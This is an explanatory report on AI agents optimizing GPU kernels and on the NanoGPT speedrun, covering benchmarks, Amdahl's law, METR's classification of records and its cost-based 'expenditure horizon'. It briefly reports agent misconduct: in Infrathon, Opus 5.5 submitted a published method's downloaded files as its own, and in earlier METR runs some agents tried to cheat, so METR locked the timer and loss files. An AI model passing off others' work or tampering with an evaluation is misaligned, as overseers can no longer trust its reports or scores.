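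A kernel can also run faster by using lower-precision numbers. Eight-bit numbers need half the memory traffic of 16-bit ones, and an H100 multiplies them about twice as fast, but the rounding errors are larger. Some speedups that appear to come from fusion may come from lower precision instead. One KernelBench problem is a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and ReLU. Zeng and colleagues report 8.11 milliseconds for a version that fused only the last two steps and 1.39 for one that fused all three. The extra fusion avoids writing the multiplication's result to memory and reading it back, which is unlikely to explain the whole 6.72-millisecond difference. The multiplication probably became faster too, because Triton, the language of the generated kernels, by default multiplies 32-bit numbers at reduced precision on recent Nvidia processors, whereas PyTorch does not.

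The last technique is to overlap communication with computation. If a GPU needs 6 milliseconds to process its data and 4 to receive the next batch from another GPU, doing one after the other takes 10. If it receives the next batch while it works on the current one, the total is close to 6.

All four techniques depend on how GPUs are built and hardly at all on what the kernel computes, so an agent can apply them to an operation that nobody has optimized before. Even the prefix-sum task has an old parallel solution, although each total depends on the one before. To total 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, a GPU can handle the two halves at the same time, getting 3, 4, 8, 9 and 5, 14, 16, 22, and then add 9 to every number in the second half. A new kernel task can easily be novel in the weakest sense even when published recipes supply most of the solution.

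### What makes a kernel unfamiliar

Rare operations are harder because the largest saving may come from algebra that applies only to them. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one step of Muon, a recent optimizer. In the test case, the step updates a 4,096-by-11,008 matrix five times. The direct program performs ten multiplications involving this large matrix. The expert version needs only four, because it does most of its calculations on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but rounding errors build up in the expert version, so it recalculates its square matrix from the large one after the second update. An agent that knows only the four general techniques would speed up all ten multiplications without removing the six that are unnecessary.

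An unusual input shape can make a good kernel slow. An H100 has 132 cores, so it can process 132 equal tiles at once, but 133 tiles take two rounds and nearly twice the time. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 operations in 440 shapes taken from the records of working servers. The best model without extra tooling reached only about 10% of the speed that the hardware allows, and many of the programs that passed simply called PyTorch. Unusual number formats cause similar trouble. Four-bit formats, for example, can represent so few values that a kernel has to store a separate scaling factor for each small group of numbers.

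Habits that a model learned from public code can be wrong for new hardware. AMD's data-centre GPUs run threads in groups of 64 and Nvidia's in groups of 32, so code written for one may fail or run slowly on the other. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *AMDKernelVault* that automatic translation can leave Nvidia's block and group sizes in place. They also released about 62,000 tested kernels in AMD's language HIP and 40,000 in Triton, which gives models more AMD code to learn from. Moving code between the two may also be less of an obstacle than these differences suggest. When Budanaz and colleagues moved agents' programs from an AMD machine to an Nvidia one, 29% of the C programs relied on features of the AMD machine, but 99% of the others still gave correct results.

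### Giving agents pages of known methods

HPCAgent-Bench contains 722 kernels, of which 262 are short loops, 179 come from scientific computing and 281 come from machine learning. Each kernel's score is its speedup over a baseline, averaged over several inputs, with no upper limit. Budanaz and colleagues used the benchmark to test whether agents lacked knowledge of standard methods. They gave some agents a packet with pages on the programming language, parallel programming and optimization methods, plus a page of hints, and gave others no packet. They ran 20 of these comparisons with three open-weight models on 40 loop kernels.

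The packet made almost no difference. Programs written by agents with the packet ran 1.05 times as fast as those written by agents without it (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11), and the share of solved tasks and the cost hardly changed. Most likely, the models had already learned what the packet contained.

A model that knows a method doesn't always use it, though. Budanaz and colleagues also ran Qwen3.8-27B 20 times on the same text-search kernel, and the results ranged from half to 100 times the baseline's speed. In five runs it wrote the textbook algorithm, which was slightly slower than the baseline. In four it used a lookup table that handles several characters at once and spread the work over many processor cores, which was typically 79 times as fast as the baseline. Measurement seems to matter more than reading. Agents that could not time their programs before submitting wrote loop kernels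 that ran at 0.86 times the speed of those by agents that could.

Advice about the particular problem has a larger effect. Each of D2K-Bench's 26 tasks comes with an expert's explanation of the best algorithm, how the data should move and which low-level tricks to use, but without the expert's code. This guidance raised the average speedup of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 1.69 to 2.49. The comparison between the two experiments is loose because they used different models and kernels, but it suggests that the models already contain general recipes and often lack the design for a specific operation, or at least that agents don't find it unprompted. Li and colleagues took their designs from systems such as FlashAttention and vLLM, whose code is public, so contamination evidently did not give the agents everything those projects contain.

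### From one kernel to the whole run

A faster kernel helps a training run only in proportion to the time that the run spends in it. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup *S* when a part that takes a fraction *p* of the time becomes *s* times as fast:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a kernel takes 30% of a run's time and an agent makes the kernel ten times as fast. The kernel now takes 3% of the original time and the rest of the run still takes 70%, so the whole run takes 73% and is 1/0.73 ≈ 1.37 times as fast. If the kernel took no time at all, the run would be only 1.43 times as fast.

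RE-Bench's fine-tuning script starts at 272 seconds, and making a kernel with a 30% share of that time ten times as fast would bring it to about 199. The official solution takes 94. An agent could reach that by speeding up a single part only if that part took at least 65% of the original time. Otherwise it has to improve several parts, which may include loading data, starting up and saving the model as well as the arithmetic. Each improvement also changes where the remaining time is spent. After the tenfold speedup, the kernel accounts for only 4% of the shortened run, so further work on it would save little time. To do well on a whole script, an agent has to measure again after each change, which single-kernel tasks do not test.

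### Kernels that are fast only when tested alone

An estimate from Amdahl's law is accurate only if the kernel runs as fast inside the program as it did in the test, which isn't always the case. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that made one layer of an image network much faster in isolation, but the new layer slowed the whole network down when they installed it. The agent had removed the delay of fetching the layer's input from main memory, which occurred only in the isolated test. In the network, the previous layer had just produced that input, so it was still in fast memory and the original code was already quick.

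Other kernels crash after passing their tests. A kernel that reads slightly past the end of its data may get harmless values in a small test program but cause an error in a full model, where the neighbouring memory is laid out differently. A language model also processes the whole prompt at once and then generates one token at a time, so an attention kernel designed for many tokens may not speed up generation.

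Zeng and colleagues built LLM4LLM to avoid these failures. It runs the real model to find which parts take the most time, has an agent write kernels for those parts, and keeps a kernel only if the complete model becomes faster and still gives correct output. Over ten workloads, the average speedup over ordinary PyTorch execution was 3.9 times on an A100, an older Nvidia processor, and 7.0 times on an H100. Ordinary PyTorch is a weak baseline for some models. The largest speedup, 33 times, was on a small Mamba model, which replaces attention with another operation. Mamba's developers already publish fast kernels for that operation, and LLM4LLM's kernels were competitive with expert kernels of this kind in some settings and slower in others. The speedup was about two times on Llama 2, where most of the time is spent on attention and matrix multiplication and PyTorch is already efficient.

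### Infrathon: a day's work on training and serving systems

Infrathon has 25 tasks, from single operations to complete training and serving workflows. Hu and colleagues gave each of six models one run per task, with 12 hours for a single operation and 24 for anything larger. The total budget was more than 11,000 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result on 17 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on six.

For Opus 5.5 and Astra, they also compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, on two tasks from each level.

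| Level | Tasks | Hours per run | Share of the time needed to reach 90% of the final score (median) | Best of four short runs as a share of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 11 | 12 | 24.6% | 102.6% |
| Component | 5 | 24 | 11.5% | 96.9% |
| Whole workflow | 9 | 24 | 40.8% | 77.3% |

For a single operation, four fresh attempts did as well as one long attempt, perhaps because the result depends mostly on picking a good design. For a whole workflow, four fresh attempts did clearly worse. Amdahl's law would lead us to expect this, since an agent has to fix one bottleneck before the next is worth fixing. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only six tasks and two models.

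In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score rose in the second half, but the median gain was only about 3%. Agents also stopped too soon. GLM 5.3 Flash declared one attention kernel finished, then made it 25% faster when the test software prompted it to continue. Some lost time to faulty measurements. Qwen 3.8 Flash compared 20 versions of a kernel before it found that every trial had run the same stored copy.

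Infrathon's tasks are less novel than their difficulty suggests. Almost all of them have a public project or published method as their reference, such as DeepSeek's library for 8-bit matrix multiplication, so a good solution to nearly the same problem is often available. Some training tasks also allow a trade-off between accuracy and time instead of requiring equal output. In one, the score is the gain in accuracy divided by the hours of training, so a run that gains 2 points in six minutes would score 20, while one that gains 10 points in an hour would score 10. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, prevents this trade-off by fixing the loss that the model has to reach.

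### Is this research or engineering?

Critics can fairly object that making a program faster is engineering rather than research. The agent is given the goal, the correct output and a number to improve, so it never has to decide what is worth studying. High scores are therefore weak evidence that it could choose a research question or interpret a confusing result.

But engineering of this kind is part of AI development. A laboratory that makes its training runs 1.37 times as fast can do 37% more of them in the same time on the same hardware. Some of this work is also published as research, such as FlashAttention. An agent that can do only this part of the job still matters for forecasts of how much AI could speed up its own development.

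One Infrathon result comes close to research. The task was to compress the stored attention data that a video model needs to generate later frames. The reference was a method published earlier in 2026, which groups similar entries and rounds what is left over to one of three values. Opus 5.5 first downloaded files from the published method and submitted them as its own, and the reviewer rejected them. Later in the same run, it developed a method that compressed the data about 20 times, compared with about 7 for the published one, with better average video quality on both models tested. On one of the models, unpacking the data took 102 seconds per video, up from 18, but total generation time rose by less than 2%.

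Opus 5.5 reached this result by transforming the leftovers with principal component analysis, rounding them with trellis quantization, and giving the most common values the shortest codes. All of these were standard data-compression tools long before 2026. The solution is an adaptation, since Opus 5.5 combined known methods where the published work had not used them.

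## The NanoGPT speedrun: where the record-setting ideas came from

The NanoGPT speedrun is a race to train a small language model to a fixed loss. It started in May 2024 from a 45-minute run, and by October 2026 contestants had cut the time to 39.9 seconds. Another run posted that month took 6.7 seconds. Each record comes with its code and often with a reference to the paper or post that inspired it, so the contest also shows which ideas worked on an altered task and where they came from.

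| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Starting point |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 10 November 2024 | 7.2 min | U-net skip connections, doubled learning rate |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several small changes to attention and the optimizers |
| September 2025 | 2.73 min | FlashAttention 3 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 77th record |
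| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Large n-gram table, new optimizer, lower precision |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | N-gram hints |

### The rules

The target comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who reproduced the smallest GPT-2 in a project called llm.c. His model reached a validation loss of 3.28 after 45 minutes on eight H100s. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository, challenge anyone to reach the same loss on the same hardware in less time. The text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. A new record has to meet three conditions:

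- The contestant leaves the streams of training and validation tokens as they are. Batch size, sequence length and the structure of the network are open to change.
- The average validation loss is at most 3.28. Results vary from run to run, so the contestant has to submit enough runs to show this at a significance level of 0.01.
- The contestant adds no extra compiler settings. These can save a few seconds of training but may stretch the untimed preparation beyond half an hour.

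Everything else is allowed, and the rules set no limit on the number of parameters. They also define the loss without reference to any kind of network. The model must give the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text a probability of at least

$$P = e^{-3.28 \times 10{,}485{,}760}$$

Any method of producing the probabilities is acceptable if they form a valid probability model of language.

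The organizers have had to interpret the rules several times. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant reached 2.77 with a tokenizer that had a little over half the usual vocabulary. Jordan and colleagues list the run as notable but outside the rules, because a new tokenizer changes the stream of tokens. Records 22 to 25 were exempt from the statistical test because the contestants had changed only how efficiently the code ran, but their average loss was about 3.281, just above the target. The organizers let these records stand because the likely cause was a change Jordan had made while re-timing an earlier record.

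### What changes when the loss is fixed

In ordinary pre-training, a developer has a compute budget and wants the lowest loss it can buy, in a model that people will go on to use. In the speedrun, a loss of 3.20 earns nothing more than 3.28, and the model has no use once the clock stops. The score depends on two quantities:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{tokens needed to reach 3.28}}{\text{tokens processed per second}}$$

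A contestant can reduce the time per step or the number of steps, even if the other increases somewhat. A method that makes each step 10% slower but cuts the number of steps by 20% is worth using, because the run takes 88% of the original time.

Most of the early progress came from training on fewer tokens. Karpathy's run used 10 billion. According to the February 2025 version of *Modded-NanoGPT*, the best run then needed 0.73 billion and took three minutes. The time had fallen by a factor of 15 and the tokens by a factor of 13.7, so the number of tokens processed per second had risen by only about 10%. Faster code probably contributed more than this 10%, since it let contestants use steps that do more work per token.

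The fixed target also favours methods that help early in training. A technique that only helps after 5 billion tokens is useless in a run that stops at 0.73 billion. The records may therefore rely on tricks that only work for one small model and one target loss. Jordan and colleagues accept that this is probably true of some, such as logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's scores for the next token can be.

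Two tests on somewhat larger models weaken that suspicion, because most of the gain remained, although it shrank with size. A second track uses a 350-million-parameter model and a target loss of 2.92, and its baseline took 5.8 hours. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the small track's methods and reached the target in 29.3 minutes, about 12 times as fast, compared with a gain of about 15 times on the small track at that point. An earlier test used the methods of October 2024, which by then had made the small model roughly 3.5 times as fast to train. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with those methods matched GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much.

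### How METR classified 77 records

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. AI agents have since worked on the contest extensively (Prime Intellect's agents alone used about 14,000 GPU-hours on a variant of it), but only four of these 77 records credit an agent. A researcher at METR reviewed the code changes with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gave each record two ratings, one of which was for depth, meaning how non-obvious the idea was.

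| Depth | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | The Muon optimizer |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field | Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the network a learned vector for each pair of neighbouring tokens |
| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning a number | Upgrading PyTorch |

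The other rating was for provenance. METR uses "invented" for what is otherwise called an original idea here.

| Provenance | Definition | Example | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Applies a technique directly from a paper or library | FlashAttention 3 | 6.7 times |
| Adapted | Builds on existing work with significant changes | U-net skip connections | 3.0 times |
| Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | Muon | 1.6 times |

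METR adds that shallow and moderate ideas together drove "roughly 21x of the 31x". It doesn't explain the arithmetic, but the three speedups in the table multiply to about 32, which matches 31 allowing for rounding. METR therefore seems to divide the old time by the new one for each record, then multiply these ratios within each class. FlexAttention cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, a ratio of 1.43. Muon cut it from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a ratio of 1.26. Together they made training 1.8 times as fast.

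Shallow and moderate ideas together made training 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Because speedups multiply, the deep and breakthrough ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Muon supplied a factor of 1.26, so all the other deep ideas in nearly two years made training only about 1.17 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count equally, shallow and moderate ideas supplied 89% of the progress. Imported ideas supplied 55%, adapted ones 32% and invented ones 14%.

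Invention became more common as the contest went on. Muon was the only invented idea among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records came from invented ideas, for a total of about 20 out of 77. Early contestants started from a 2019 design, so they could add position encodings, activation functions and attention kernels that researchers had already published. After record 20, the time fell by a further factor of about 2.1. Invented ideas contributed a factor of about 1.27, or roughly a third of the reduction on a logarithmic scale. Since they also made up a third of those records, a late invented idea reduced the time about as much as a late borrowed one.

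Some shallow changes saved more time than deep ones. Halving the softcapping limit cut training time by 4.8%, and upgrading PyTorch in October 2024 cut it by 8%. Paired Head Attention, a mechanism for which METR found no clear precedent, cut it by 3.1%.

The classes have weaknesses. One person made the ratings, and many records bundle several changes under one label. An idea from early 2026 could hardly qualify as a breakthrough by March, because the definition requires wide adoption. The record list also omits failed attempts, so readers can't tell from it how many original ideas failed for each one that worked.

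Crediting a whole record to one class also understates Muon's contribution. Records 4 and 6 only improved Muon and spread its work over the eight GPUs, and together they made training another 1.3 times as fast. Since METR counts only one invention in the first 20 records, it must have classed that gain as adapted or imported. If the gain were counted as invention, the speedup from invention would rise from 1.6 to about 2.1 times.

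### FlexAttention, an imported technique

Until November 2024, contestants trained on separate sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each token had about 512 earlier tokens as context on average, and the first had none. Longer sequences would give more context, but the number of scores in ordinary attention grows with the square of the sequence length. A single sequence of 65,536 tokens needs about 2.1 billion scores per head.

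FlexAttention, which PyTorch's developers had just released, avoids most of that computation. The user writes a short rule for which pairs of positions may interact, and PyTorch compiles it into a fused kernel that skips blocks in which every pair is forbidden. If the rule lets each token attend to at most 1,024 earlier tokens, the number of scores falls from 2.1 billion to about 67 million, and almost every token in a long document still has the full 1,024 tokens of context. Record 12 switched to sequences of 65,536 tokens and cut the training time by 30%.

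The sophisticated kernel came from PyTorch, and METR describes the contribution as "essentially migrating to it". Record 29 added another imported kernel, FlashAttention 3, in September 2025. That record saved 4.8 seconds in total, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account from 2025, attributes about 3 of them to the kernel. Its estimates for the whole three months add up to about 19 seconds saved by changes to the model and its training, compared with 9 by engineering. Many of the model and training changes had appeared only in the repository. They were new when contestants found them, but a model later trained on the public repository may have learned them all.

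### U-net skip connections, an adapted technique

The U-net is a 2015 network for marking regions in medical images. Its first half shrinks the image step by step, which helps the network recognise what the image contains but discards fine detail. Its second half enlarges the image again, and at each size a skip connection restores detail by copying the first half's output to the matching layer in the second.

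A transformer never shrinks its input, so the original reason for the connections doesn't apply. Record 11 kept only the pattern. In a network of 12 layers, the last layer also receives the output of the first, the eleventh receives that of the second, and so on towards the middle. The network learns a weight for each connection:

$$\text{input}_{12} = \text{output}_{11} + w\,\text{output}_{1}$$

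Here *w* is a learned number, and the other pairs use the same form. One plausible benefit is that the late layers get direct access to information about the individual tokens, which the middle layers have mixed together.

The record cut the time by 8%, from 7.8 minutes to 7.2. It also doubled the learning rate, so the published times don't show how much each change contributed. Someone who knew the U-net well would still have had to guess that half of its design would help in a network without the problem it was meant to solve. That guess was a bigger step than installing a library, although every part of the idea was nine years old.

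### Muon, an original technique

Optimizers such as Adam treat each weight as a separate number, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. An update to a matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own size. In practice, a few directions are often much larger than the rest, so the network learns quickly along those few and slowly along the others. Muon makes all the directions nearly the same size before applying the update.

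The exact way to do this is a singular value decomposition, which is too slow to run at every step. Muon uses an approximation that needs only matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. It divides the update by its overall size, calls the result *X*, and repeats the following step five times:

$$X_{\text{new}} = 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{\top})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

The step leaves the directions unchanged and turns each size *s* into 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. Suppose two directions have sizes of 0.9 and 0.01. Over five steps, the first size becomes 0.82, 0.95, 0.75, 1.05 and then 0.68, while the second becomes 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and then 0.70. The first direction starts 90 times as large as the second, but they end up almost equal. The sizes never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan and colleagues found that this hardly matters. They chose coefficients that enlarge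 small directions as fast as possible, so that five steps are enough.

By one estimate, a model learns about 1.5 times as much per token with Muon as with Adam, and Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. That would cut a run to about 68% of its former time, but the first Muon record cut it only to 79%. The early version probably wasted time by repeating the same arithmetic on every GPU, since record 6 saved another 14% by dividing that work among them.

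Even this original idea builds on much earlier work. The repeated step is a variant of a method that Günther Schulz published in 1933. In 2024, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse proposed using it inside Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, and Bernstein sent Jordan the draft. Jordan and colleagues worked out most of the details in a different contest, which rewards fast training of a small image classifier. METR reasonably calls Muon invented, because nobody had published this optimizer before, but the invention consisted of combining existing methods in a new way and running many experiments. An evaluator who required an idea to have no precedents would therefore have to reject Muon, the best idea the speedrun has produced.

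Muon also removes some of the doubt about whether small-scale tricks transfer to large models. METR notes that two large Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, used it in 2025. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's starting model. Moonshot had to modify the optimizer because attention scores grew out of control during large runs. Its version shrinks the weights that produce those scores whenever the scores pass a threshold. Few of the other 76 records have had comparable success.

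### From 39.9 seconds to 6.7

In October 2026 Herman Brunborg posted a run of 6.7 seconds. Brunborg (2026) calculates in *N-gram hinted language modeling* that earlier records since January 2025 had together cut the time by 81.4%, and that this run cut the remaining time by 83.2%.

The method relies on n-grams, which are sequences of *n* tokens. While the GPUs train the network, Brunborg uses the computer's CPUs, which would otherwise have little to do, to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of training text. At each position, the program looks up the preceding tokens in the table and passes the most common continuations to the network as hints. After "if you prick us, do we not", for example, the hint would be "bleed". The network learns how much weight to give these hints.

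Long n-grams are much rarer than short ones but predict what comes next more reliably. Networks learn the rare ones poorly because seeing a passage once or twice barely changes the weights. The validation text includes lines from *Moby-Dick*, the Book of Revelation and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's. Most of the total gain, however, comes from ordinary phrases such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

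The hints save so much time because the target is an average. Suppose a fifth of the tokens get good hints and have an average loss of 1.0. The rest then need an average of only 3.85 to bring the total average to 3.28. A network reaches 3.85 early in training, when the loss is still falling steeply, and takes far longer to get from there to 3.28. The real saving is smaller than in this example, because tokens without a good hint are harder than average.

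Earlier contestants had been moving toward this idea. In early 2026, Bigram Hash Embedding saved 5.3%. There are about 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, so it assigns them to a smaller table in which some pairs share a row. The 39.9-second run included such a table, with 84.6 million rows. But the network has to learn the vectors in a hash embedding during the run, whereas Brunborg's table contains the actual continuations as soon as it is built.

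Brunborg calls the run a world record, but the organizers decide that by merging the code into the repository, and Brunborg's own description does not establish that they have merged it. The data rule is the most open to dispute. Brunborg does not alter the validation text, and the hints depend only on earlier tokens, so the result can still be a valid probability model. But the table covers about 50 times as much text as the early 2025 runs, which used 0.73 billion tokens, and nearly four times as much as Karpathy's original run. It is a matter of interpretation whether counting those extra tokens modifies the training pipeline.

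There is a stronger case that the run no longer answers the original question. The target of 3.28 was a stand-in for a model as good as the smallest GPT-2. Until 2026 contestants reached it mainly by making a network learn faster, so a record was evidence about how to train networks. A network that reaches 3.28 with the help of a table may be much weaker than GPT-2 when the table is removed, and a low loss on memorised quotations doesn't show that it would match GPT-2 on other tasks. The table is also far larger than GPT-2. Its raw text alone takes up 74 gigabytes at two bytes per token, while GPT-2's 124 million weights take up a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes each. Parameter Golf, which the speedrun inspired, rules out this approach with its 16-megabyte limit.

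In Brunborg's defence, the contest has always rewarded whatever reaches the target loss fastest, and the organizers chose to define the target as a probability, not a type of network. Lookup is also a serious technique in large models. DeepSeek's Engram design, published in January 2026, gives a language model a large n-gram memory, and Bigram Hash Embedding drew on it.

The hints look adapted by METR's definitions. Counting n-grams was the standard way to model language before neural networks, and by 2022 researchers had published several ways to combine a network with a searchable body of text. Yet the speedrun's contestants set nearly 100 records before anyone tried this combination, which made training six times as fast. So even when many capable people have worked on a task for two years, an evaluator can't assume they have tried every useful idea in the published literature.

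## AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers have asked agents to reproduce old speedrun records, to beat the newest record, and to work on a separate track that counts training steps instead of seconds. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what the agents could look up and which human records they might have seen in their own training.

### Reproducing old records from hints

The earliest large test is now mostly of historical interest, because its models date from early 2025. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the contest's first 21 records into 19 tasks. In each one, the agent receives the training script of one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It works either without help or with a description of the change that people made, at one or more of three levels:

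- Level 1 is pseudocode, an outline of the new code.
- Level 2 is a description in ordinary prose.
- Level 3 is a miniature research paper about the change.

The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers, so an agent that matches the next record scores 100%. For example, FlexAttention cut the record from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 10% of that gain on average, which corresponds to a time of about 6.98 minutes.

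Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five search procedures, which differ in how the agent picks an earlier attempt to build on. Each run allowed 20 attempts. Without hints, no combination of model and procedure recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The table shows the range of results with hints across the five procedures.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
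|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 13–23% | 5–18% |
| Prose | 16–26% | 6–10% | 9–19% | 3–14% |
| Mini-paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 15–24% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 14–26% | 10–31% |

Even when given the trick in pseudocode, prose and a paper, the best agent recovered less than half of the speedup. Not knowing the trick was therefore only part of the problem, and the agents also had trouble turning a description into code that ran. Of the three kinds of hint, pseudocode helped o3-mini most, probably because it leaves the least to work out. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, because its attempts at the complicated changes often crashed.

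Zhao and colleagues also tried adding an explanation of FlexAttention with usage examples, but o3-mini's result on that record fell from 10% to 6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 9% to 7%. In another experiment, errors accumulated when o3-mini had to build each record on its own earlier code. Even with all the hints, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

These agents had no web search tool. Many of the records may have been public before the models' training ended, although FlexAttention, released in August 2024, was possibly too recent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Seeing the records in training can't have helped the agents much, given how badly they did even when they were given the answer.

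Memorization is a serious problem with newer models, because a benchmark made of old speedrun records now partly tests recall of those records. In METR's trial runs starting from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply the speedrun's known improvements. It began with value embeddings, an extra set of learned token vectors that had produced record 14. GPT-5.5 didn't write anything similar, but it made changes very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24. METR didn't use these runs as evidence.

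### What a 1% speedup costs

METR's July 2026 study avoided most of this problem by starting from a recent record. It also compared people and agents on one scale, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that this is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than humans only below that budget.

To find the horizon, METR estimated the cost of human progress. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which together took 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion. Where METR could compare these estimates with the contributors' own, Claude's were too low, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which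 METR rounded to $2,500.

If *g*(*x*) is an agent's percentage gain after spending *x* dollars, the horizon is the budget at which

$$g(x) = \frac{x}{2500}$$

Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300. At that point the agent had made the training run about 1.3% faster. The same money would pay for 22 hours of a contributor's time, which at METR's price would also buy a speedup of about 1.3%. When the agent reached its $10,000 limit, its speedup had risen only to about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, whereas $10,000 of human labor should produce a 4% speedup.

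METR tested six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR retimed the code. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest up to April 2026 at about $250,000.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work.

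| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon of Opus 4.8 grows 120-fold between the first row and the last, and at the lowest price GPT-5.5 has a longer horizon than Opus 4.8. The true price may well be above $2,500, because METR's estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas over the year. Those hours add about 28 to each of that person's 18 records, which more than doubles the average of 24 hours in the interviews. The estimate also omits the work of outside researchers whose papers the contributors used.

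A different bias works against the agents, whose costs include GPU time while the human costs cover only labor. The two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing for all their records, so including that would barely raise the human costs. The agents had 32 GPUs available around the clock, and experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' costs. METR thinks a more economical setup would cut the agents' costs considerably but probably wouldn't raise their largest speedup.

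METR also estimated that a 1% gain took about two hours of work when the idea was imported and roughly eight times as long when it was invented. However, METR told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that invented ideas had probably taken substantial time, which may account for some of the difference.

### What the agents changed

The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Its code already included earlier human improvements and at least one by an agent. METR's description of the setup does not mention internet access. Opus 4.8's training data runs to May 2026, so it could include later human records. The other models' training data ends before record 78. No model could name any later records when METR asked, and METR regards the agents' improvements as genuine discoveries.

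The agents' changes were mostly small adjustments. The largest gain by Opus 4.8, 0.6–0.8%, came from shortening the training schedule and giving more of it to the final stage, which uses longer sequences. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of the script, largely variations on a few settings. It gained 0.4% by changing the code that loads the training data, an improvement it found by examining how long individual steps took. The contest's maintainer called this change the "coolest one" of the batch.

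The maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to merge, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, Opus 4.8 spent $10,000 on a speedup of about 0.9%, which contributors would have supplied for roughly $2,250. The maintainer rejected changes that were too closely tailored to the target loss of 3.28. For example, GPT-5.5 stopped updating some of the largest layers once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time but would be little use to anyone training a different model.

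Some agents tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that they couldn't edit. It also checks that the network is untrained when the timer starts.

People also waste effort: the contributor who devised Paired Head Attention tried about 30 ideas over roughly three days, and most failed. But Paired Head Attention, a change to the network's design, cut the time by 3.1%, twice as much as Opus 4.8 achieved in its whole run.

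The July study is somewhat dated because, as The Decoder points out, it does not cover Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. METR has since tested newer models on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which METR (2026) describes as a constrained version of the contest. The July study also leaves out people who work with an agent, which is how most researchers use AI. METR's November pilot does not show how much AI helps them, because nobody in it worked without AI.

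### Agents that could read public submissions

The track that counts training steps is called the optimizer track because contestants can change little besides the optimizer and its settings. In a July talk, *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) said the track had opened a few months earlier. He called it closer to research than the main contest because contestants look for the best method regardless of how long each step takes.

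Prime Intellect ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on a track of the NanoGPT speedrun for about two weeks in spring 2026. The reference version of Muon needed 3,500 training steps, and the best public record when the runs began was 3,225, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

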